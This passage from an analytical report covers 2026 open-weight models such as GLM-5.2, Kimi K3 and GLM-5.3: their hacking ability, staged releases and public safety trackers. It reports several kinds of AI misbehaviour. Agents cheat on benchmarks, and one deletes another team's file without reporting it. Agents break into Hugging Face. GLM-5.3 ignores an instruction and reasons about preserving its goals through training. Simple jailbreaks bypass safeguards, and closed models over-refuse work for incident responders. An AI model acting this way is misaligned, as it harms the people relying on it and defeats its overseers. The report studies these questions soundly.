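It is less clear why the stated purpose matters so much. CAISI suggests that GLM-5.2's safeguards fully prevent help with hacking only when the request is openly malicious. Refusal training would have this effect if most of its examples showed obvious bad intent. Sun and colleagues similarly suspected that the models of 2023 had memorised dangerous-sounding words.

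But CAISI's two hacking tests differed in format as well as purpose. The 30 requests were single questions requiring a written answer, while the exploit tasks were long sessions in which the model used tools. Z.ai may have given the model less refusal training for agent work. To separate the two explanations, a tester could repeat the exploit tasks with a stated criminal purpose and reword the 30 requests as neutral technical questions.

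Reports from security firms favour the first explanation. A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that soon after the release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 would help them, and that some found it enough to claim a defensive purpose. These accounts don't include a success rate. They are compatible with CAISI's jailbreak results because a jailbreak leaves the malicious request in place and tries to get the model to answer it anyway, whereas changing the stated purpose removes what GLM-5.2 seems to react to.

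This makes the 30 overt requests a poor guide to how often the model would help a real attacker with a little patience, although they are a good test of whether it recognises open malice. Real attackers have no reason to announce what they are doing.

### What refusals can achieve in open weights

CAISI tested only models with their trained-in safeguards intact, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. If a skilled attacker hosts their own copy, it may hardly matter whether the model as released refuses most harmful requests or none.

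Hacking is a particularly hard case for an open-weight developer. UK AISI points out that losing system-level safeguards matters especially in dual-use fields. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. A hosted provider can check the account, the user's other requests and any proof of identity, while a downloaded model has only the conversation, which the user writes.

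But having the weights doesn't make someone a skilled attacker. The consultant from GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had found were not very good, and that most attackers still lacked the skill to use the tools at scale. Those comments came within ten days of the model's release, too early to show much about what attackers later learned to do with it.

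### The case for a model that doesn't refuse

Defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers, so a model that refuses dual-use work also refuses to help defenders. The best-known example of this problem is from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved between internal computer clusters over a weekend.

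To find out what had happened, the company had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The work involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and completed in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Self-hosting also meant that the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

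Fortune (2026) later identified the closed models that had refused a large part of the investigative work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. OpenAI said that a combination of its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had carried out the attack. An open-weight model did the investigation instead of Opus and Fable.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that attackers ignore guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI, went further and said there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

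Delangue runs a business built on open models and has opposed restrictions on them, as Forlini notes. Hugging Face was more restrained than either man in its own disclosure, writing that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising other organisations to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before an emergency.

Closed developers had reason to set strict guardrails that summer. In June, according to Forlini, the US government had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards against hacking. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) says the strong guardrails on such models also block more legitimate work by mistake. A developer will probably accept many of these mistakes if a single jailbreak could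 lose it permission to sell a model.

The incident is good evidence that over-refusal can delay defenders when they are short of time, but weaker evidence that models should help anyone build exploits. Hugging Face needed a model to read attack code, reconstruct a timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched, whereas CAISI's ten tasks required a model to write a working attack. A model could in principle do the first and refuse the second, so a useful test would measure the two separately. Neither CAISI's safeguard tests nor SaferAI's reported results do this, so they don't show whether a safeguard that stops attackers would also stop defenders.

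### SaferAI's reply

Delangue also says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Papadatos calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The reason is that attackers put a model to use sooner than defenders, even though both get it on the same day. A ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, and a hospital can't change its defences that fast.

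Hugging Face's experience partly supports Papadatos. The company had engineers who could set up a 753-billion-parameter model during an emergency and servers big enough to run it, and few hospitals have either. But keeping GLM-5.2 private wouldn't have stopped this intruder, which didn't depend on open weights, and would have left Hugging Face without the model that worked.

The disagreement is partly about whether defenders could get such help another way. A provider can verify its customers and lift restrictions for security teams, which would address much of Delangue's complaint without giving everyone else the same access. Z.ai first offered the successor model, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners, according to Axios. But this arrangement requires defenders to get approval in advance, and it works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

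## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: testing before the weights are released

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model as a service and publishes the weights later. Until then, outsiders can test the model while the developer can still retrain it or decide not to release the weights. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the ten developers' reports they examined in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, both Z.ai and Moonshot AI were offering models as a service shortly before publishing the weights.

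| Model | Available as a service | Weights public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 16 June | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Promised by 27 July | Up to 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August, to selected partners | 4 September | 21 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |

A developer may delay releasing a model's weights for commercial reasons unrelated to safety, since it can charge for access without competition while it is the model's only host.

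### A week of testing for Kimi K3

UK AISI had planned to wait for Kimi K3's weights before testing the model. Instead, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, a week after the service opened and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

They used two tests that they had already run on other models. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and its highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Its steps get longer and more specialised towards the end, as TechInformed points out, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work. The decimals in the first row below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

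| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best models |

Of the open-weight models the two institutes had tested, Kimi K3 was the best at hacking, but it was still far behind the best closed models. Based on its one complete attack, the institutes concluded that it was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

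One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts might alert somebody on a real network, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge these differences.

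Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the evaluators could run only some of their tests on it. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models. They ran the American models with system-level safeguards off to measure the most those models could do. The table therefore compares the models' abilities and doesn't show how likely each is to help a criminal.

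The institutes' only finding on that question was that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. The Decoder reported that the model assisted "without pushback", which goes slightly further than the institutes did. They published no refusal rate, and their tasks were technical ones of a kind that GLM-5.2 never refused, although it refused most requests that stated a criminal purpose. Kimi K3 might also refuse such requests, but the joint assessment doesn't cover them.

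The Decoder also offers an explanation for why Kimi K3 scored low on hacking despite doing well on general tests. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about exploits. The scores fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training the model to hack.

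### Whether the finding changed the release

The institutes' testing apparently did not change the release. TechInformed reports that Moonshot went on to publish the weights and a technical report, and mentions no new safeguard or delay prompted by the institutes. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback.'* that the weights were out by the end of July.

The weights came with a custom licence whose conditions are mainly commercial. Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they meet certain criteria, and products above a set number of users or amount of revenue must carry its branding. Internal use is exempt. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 is too big for most people to run themselves. The licence may give Moonshot some control over large hosting companies, but it would not stop a criminal group that had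 the hardware to run the model.

It is unclear what the finding should have changed. The institutes' main message was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the frontier, which a developer could easily read as a reason to go ahead with the release. Four days would also have been very little time to retrain and retest a model of that size.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August and said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights (Baptista and Chen, Reuters).

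The reason was the model's skill at hacking. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Z.ai's model card says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding security flaws, so some improvement was expected. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai did not expect the model to become so much better at turning flaws into attacks.

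Z.ai's own scores show the difference. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, while the other two tests measure how well it can build exploits.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours, of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

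GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym drew the headlines but means little, because its lead over either American rival is smaller than the margin of error. Z.ai ran the 1,507 tasks only once, which gives a margin of nearly two percentage points. The rise on the exploit tests is far too large to be chance. It also casts doubt on the kind of reasoning OpenAI used for gpt-oss, whose hacking ability had barely improved with the company's extra training. Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploit score in about two months without changing the base model. A typical attacker lacks Z.ai's skills, but the result shows that testing GLM-5.2 in June couldn't establish how much further training might improve it.

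During the delay, selected security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Z.ai called this a "staged approach to release", according to traeai. Baptista and Chen describe three layers of protection: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks while still allowing bug fixing, teaching and authorised tests. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

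Z.ai also put the model to defensive use. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), it launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, and offered free scans to people who maintain open-source software. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. A few weeks' head start can help defenders if they use it to fix the flaws the model finds.

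However, the arrangement had a gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence before it released those of the full model, and that Flash had already been available on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with the full model's 753 billion, and later proved quite capable of building an attack.

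### Which protections survived the release

Two of Z.ai's three layers, the screening and the monitoring, work only on a server that Z.ai controls. Verified access has the same weakness unless the public weights lack the functions it restricts. Only the refusal training could still work in a downloaded copy, and Z.ai acknowledged when it announced the model that it wouldn't be able to control what people did with the weights.

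Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GLM-5.2, ran the officially released GLM-5.3 weights through 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Even if Z.ai withheld sensitive functions from the public version, that version could still break into several machines in sequence and extract data.

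This also doesn't show how much the three weeks of extra work improved the refusals. The safeguards might have been even weaker without the delay. To find out, a tester would have to send the same requests to the August version and the September weights.

### Anthropic's warning

The strongest criticism of the release came from a competitor, Anthropic, which published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, much as Claude Mythos Preview could, and that its release significantly increased what malicious actors could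 do, though defenders could also benefit.

*GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Le Fil IA, an automated news digest, adds in *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3...* (2026) that the smaller Flash model built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and that copies of GLM-5.3 without safeguards were already circulating.

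Anthropic's Claude competes with Z.ai's models, and five months earlier Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to chosen defenders, saying such a model was too dangerous to release widely. It would gain if customers or governments came to see open weights as reckless. So the paper deserves a close look, but its claims about GLM-5.3 are unusually easy to check because anyone with enough hardware can repeat the attacks on the same weights.

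Others have partly done so. CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Le Fil IA says its tests confirmed Anthropic's conclusions. Irregular got no refusals. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score of 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July, although Z.ai and CAISI may have scored the test slightly differently.

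The comparison with Claude deserves more suspicion. Like CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, it compares a model without filters to a service with its filters on, and in this case one of the competitors also chose the attacks.

### The dispute over open weights

Three days after the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and the warning came weeks after its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

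Z.ai argues that defenders of ordinary software shouldn't depend on a few closed companies for the tools to protect it. It wrote that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". Wagner compared the plan to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, except that Z.ai treated openness as an advantage. The comparison holds only for the first three weeks, because everyone had the model after 4 September, while Glasswing's members kept their head start for months.

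*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 V8 flaws. But Brockman was responding to GLM-5.3, not Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on the same benchmark. The joint assessment had come out three weeks before anyone outside Z.ai's circle could try GLM-5.3.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models on Interconnects, made a better argument on 6 October. The weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to them, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models. He still took the model's abilities seriously. In August he had called its scores "somewhat astounding" and said the spread of strong hacking skills was inevitable.

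A month without a known attack is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model, because no company has records of what people do with their own copies, and a victim who finds malicious code can seldom tell which model wrote it. Serious intrusions may also go unnoticed for more than a month. Lambert's observation makes an immediate wave of spectacular attacks unlikely, but ordinary attacks could still be slowly increasing.

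The two sides mostly agree about what GLM-5.3 can do. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from it, and whether keeping it private would have achieved anything when comparable models were likely to follow. None of the tests described here answers either question. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, so governments may have to decide before there is evidence on these questions.

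### A model that reasons about its own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published on 15 October, Apollo Research (2026) reported that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its conduct in training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo worries that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

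Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A model that takes this into account could act during training in ways that preserve its existing tendencies. Developers might then think they had corrected a fault when the model had only behaved well enough to keep it. Apollo's finding is much milder, since the reasoning was occasional and its aim appeared benign. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what determines its behaviour.

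Models other than GLM-5.3 also do this. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour based on how it will affect future checkpoints, the successive versions that a developer saves during training. The paper also describes evidence that some models refer to these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

With access to the weights, researchers can read the model's reasoning in full, whereas a closed provider may show only a summary. They can run the same version thousands of times to look for a rare behaviour, or change a line of the reasoning to see whether the model acts differently. Other groups can repeat the work on an identical copy.

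The first step doesn't strictly require the weights, because a service that displayed the complete reasoning would reveal the same passages. The most important question is whether such reasoning ever changed the course of GLM-5.3's training. Settling it would require the intermediate checkpoints and the training environments, but a release of weights includes only the finished model.

### What a few weeks can reveal

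Outside findings on GLM-5.3 took much longer to appear than Z.ai's three weeks. The last row of the table refers to a study by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The date for Irregular is that of a news report, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

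| Published in 2026 | Assessment | Days after the announcement | Days after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | CAISI, hacking ability | 34 | 13 |
| 29 September | Anthropic, exploits and safeguards | 46 | 25 |
| 15 October | Apollo Research, reasoning about training | 62 | 41 |
| 29 October | Irregular, simulated attacks and obedience to instructions | 76 | 55 |
| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute, attack code | 77 | 56 |

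The last column is more encouraging than the one before it. CAISI published its assessment 13 days after the weights came out, so three weeks with full access from the start might have been enough, though CAISI may have begun work before the release. The joint test of Kimi K3 took a week at most. A short interval is enough to run existing benchmarks and find out whether a model refuses ordinary hacking tasks. For both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, those findings mattered most to the argument about release.

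Problems that no existing test covers take longer to find. In one study, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review of the transcripts showed that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model had partly been comparing the altered code with an original it already knew. When Irregular told it not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach the right answers. Someone who looked only at the scores would have overestimated its skill at discovering flaws and missed that it had broken the instruction. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so the problem isn't specific to open-weight models.

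Some tests also can't be run on a hosted model. An ordinary API doesn't let outsiders measure how easily fine-tuning removes the refusals, or whether a compressed copy behaves like the original. A developer can get round this by giving the weights privately to a few evaluators, or by carrying out the hostile training itself, as OpenAI did. Hosting a model before releasing its weights can provide records of how people try to misuse it, which laboratory tests don't. But Z.ai first opened GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, who were unlikely to misuse it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the company would learn little about how criminals might use the model.

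Test results from the interval must also be able to change the release decision. Moonshot and Z.ai both announced release dates for their weights before outsiders had reported any findings. Z.ai missed its date by about a week, so the date could at least move. Neither Axios nor Baptista and Chen mention any test result that would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights. OpenAI's threshold for gpt-oss was vague, and OpenAI itself judged whether the model met it, but the company had committed in advance to treating some results as ruling out a release.

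## Public trackers that score open and closed models side by side

Most outside findings on GLM-5.3 came too late to influence its release, partly because each team assessed the model as a separate project. A public tracker runs the same tests on one model after another and publishes the results in one place. Three trackers now cover both open-weight and proprietary models. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), and the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

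### How repeated scoring could shorten the lag

Much of the work in an assessment is writing or choosing the questions, building any simulated environments and deciding how to grade the answers. A tracker's operators do most of this once, so when a new open-weight model comes out, they can run the existing tests and compare the results with those they already have for proprietary models.

Stanford researchers called for standard public testing in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which scored 24 models on five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. *HELM Safety* cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Developers mostly reported a narrow selection of their own, so a buyer might not find the same test for two rival models. Some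 outside results were no more useful for choosing a model, because the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, had published results for five models without naming them.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a dashboard that avoids both problems by testing named models on the same questions. Its Risk Index averages six tests of high-risk behaviour into a score from 0 to 100, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

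Repeated testing can also be cheap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the statistical method that CAISI had used for capability scores to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough if testers chose each one based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The method can also help detect when a provider has changed the model behind an API, or when a model is deliberately underperforming in a simple way.

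Ten questions can stand in for a whole benchmark because models tend to differ in regular ways. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the variation: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A model with an unusual fault could still get a normal score. For instance, Irregular discovered GLM-5.3's use of remembered code only when it read the transcripts.

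A tracker also has to publish quickly. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* dates the platform's report on the first quarter of 2026 to 29 May, 59 days after the quarter ended. A model released in early January could have been out for almost five months before appearing in it, and Z.ai was replacing its GLM models about every ten weeks. Gray Swan publishes a separate report on each model. The five newest reports at launch were dated 10 to 18 November, but all covered proprietary models from Google and OpenAI, so they don't show how quickly Gray Swan reports on open-weight releases.

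### Coverage and methods

| | Concordia AI | Artificial Analysis | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models from 15 developers in 2025 | 56 models | 78 model reports, though some tests cover only 20 models |
| Subjects | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, loss of control | Hacking, self-harm, child safety, weapons of mass harm | Nine areas, including weapons, security, manipulation and bias |
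| Tests | Established benchmarks | Four public evaluations and one of its own | 17 benchmarks of its own, with private questions |
| Form of result | Capability scores, safety scores and risk indices | One score that combines refusals and over-refusal | A separate rate for each test |
| Operator's position | AI safety consultancy | Benchmarking firm with 26 industry partners on its list of risks | Pays for its public tests and sells private ones to developers |

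"Loss of control" means the risk that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of this, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

### Rough parity in 2025

Concordia AI's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, compared open-weight and proprietary models. The most capable models were mostly proprietary, but across the wider field the two groups had similar levels of capability and safety. Open-weight models scored notably lower only on biological risks.

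Similar averages can hide large differences between developers. In a test with 31 jailbreak methods, 40% of all models scored above 80 out of 100 and 20% scored below 60. Only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80. The proprietary models also included xAI's Grok, whose loss-of-control risk had risen sharply. A group containing both Claude and Grok can have an unremarkable average, which is little help to a buyer judging either one.

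The report also shows how much refusal rates depend on the test.

| Test of harmful requests | Models that refused more than 80% | Models with low refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval, biology | 40% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench, biology | 15% | 35% refused fewer than a fifth |
| SOSBench, chemistry | 30% | 25% refused fewer than two-fifths |

Both biology tests concern harmful requests, but far more models passed the 80% mark on one than on the other. A claim about the share of models with "adequate" biological safeguards therefore means little unless it names the test.

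Concordia AI reported that the highest risk index reached by any model so far rose over a year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This measure can never fall, and it describes the riskiest models rather than typical ones. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then declined in hacking, biology and chemistry.

A more capable model can be riskier even if its safeguards are no worse. Concordia AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, were far more capable than other models but about as safe. Reasoning models made up most of the models for which no rival was both more capable and less safe.

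Concordia AI reported that in early 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise could come from changes in scoring between versions. The finding of parity is also more than a year old and predates GLM-5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it can't be assumed to hold for the open-weight models that governments worried about in 2026.

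### A single score for refusals

Artificial Analysis uses a narrower measure of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects. Its four public evaluations are versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

The final score is a "refusal-weighted mean", in which refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. If it is a simple weighted average, the score is *wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*, where *R* is the percentage of harmful requests refused, *C* is the percentage of harmless requests answered, and *w* is the weight on refusals.

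Which model ranks higher can depend on how a tracker weights refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. In an invented example, a proprietary service refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while an open-weight model refuses 88% and answers 95%. The open-weight model ranks higher if the two rates count equally, but the proprietary service ranks higher if refusing harmful requests counts for much more.

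| Weight on refusals | Proprietary service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| 75% | 91.0 | 89.8 |

The ranking changes at a weight of about 71%. Weighting refusals heavily tends to favour services with strict filters, like the one DeepSeek put around R1. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight by the severity of the harms it covers, which are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. An office that worries more about a chatbot refusing ordinary work would do better to look at the two rates separately.

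The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. It also leaves out data privacy because it depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis plans to add such areas later. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated political propaganda in one language, and for now a model could do that and still do well on the index.

The most important choice in comparing the two groups is how to run each model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with any filters those services have, and runs open-weight models locally, with unmodified weights and no safety filters. The aim is to simulate "how a motivated actor could engage with each model". The index is therefore useful for assessing misuse, because it measures how much harmful help a person could get from each model by the easily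 available route.

The scores are a less direct guide for a company choosing a model, although Artificial Analysis also wants to help with that decision, because a company that runs an open-weight model with a good filter may be better protected than the score suggests. The open-weight scores don't describe the worst case either, because they leave out copies that someone has trained not to refuse.

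Ubicloud's July comparison took nearly the opposite approach and gave providers no credit for blocking a prompt before it reached the model. This compares the models themselves more directly but understates the protection that customers of a closed service get. Artificial Analysis separately checks whether refusals came from the API or the model, which helps readers see how much of a lead might come from filters.

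Most of the index also relies on public evaluations, which developers can prepare for and which may be saturated. The adversarial test should help distinguish models, but only by their resistance to techniques that are already common.

### Cheating when nobody is attacking

Gray Swan also tests how agents behave on ordinary tasks. Its benchmark for "reward hacking" measures how often an agent cheats, for instance by tampering with the software that scores its work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

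The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. It covers 20 models, four of them open-weight.

| Model | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Proprietary | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Proprietary | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Proprietary | 8.0–19.5% |
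| Claude Opus 5 | Proprietary | 14.1% |
| The four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Proprietary | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Proprietary | 62.8% |

At least nine of the 16 proprietary models cheated less often than any of the open-weight ones. But the two models that cheated most often were proprietary, and the best open-weight model cheated slightly less often than Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than among the open-weight models.

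Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders is uncertain. The difference between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to be due to chance.

Filters probably don't explain these results, because they usually look for dangerous subjects, and a request to tidy up some files contains none. The cheating test therefore probably reveals more about how developers trained their models than a test of refusals does. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

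The concern about cheating extends beyond tests. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a hacking benchmark. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring software. Anthropic research published in August found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

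### Misuse and hijacking

Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks cover 54 models and measure the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. Attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) tested only closed models and found a much wider range. An attacker could find a reusable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but would probably need more than $14,000 to find one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one existed.

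The models rank differently again in tests of agent hijacking. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models, which cheated more than their main rivals, were among the hardest to hijack. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from a family of open-weight models, did badly, and Faisal says attacks on it succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". No whole number of successes out of 15 gives 94.3%, so the figure is probably the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. If so, each attempt would have about a 17% chance of success, assuming attempts were independent and equally likely to work.

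One Nemotron model's hijacking result can't establish that open-weight models are easy to hijack, and GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) has a headline saying that open models fared worst. That may fit Nemotron's hijacking result, but not the cheating test, where the proprietary models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash came last.

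### From one attempt to many

Gray Swan finds many of its attacks through public contests, for which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. It relaunched them in October with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to make AI models behave harmfully, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

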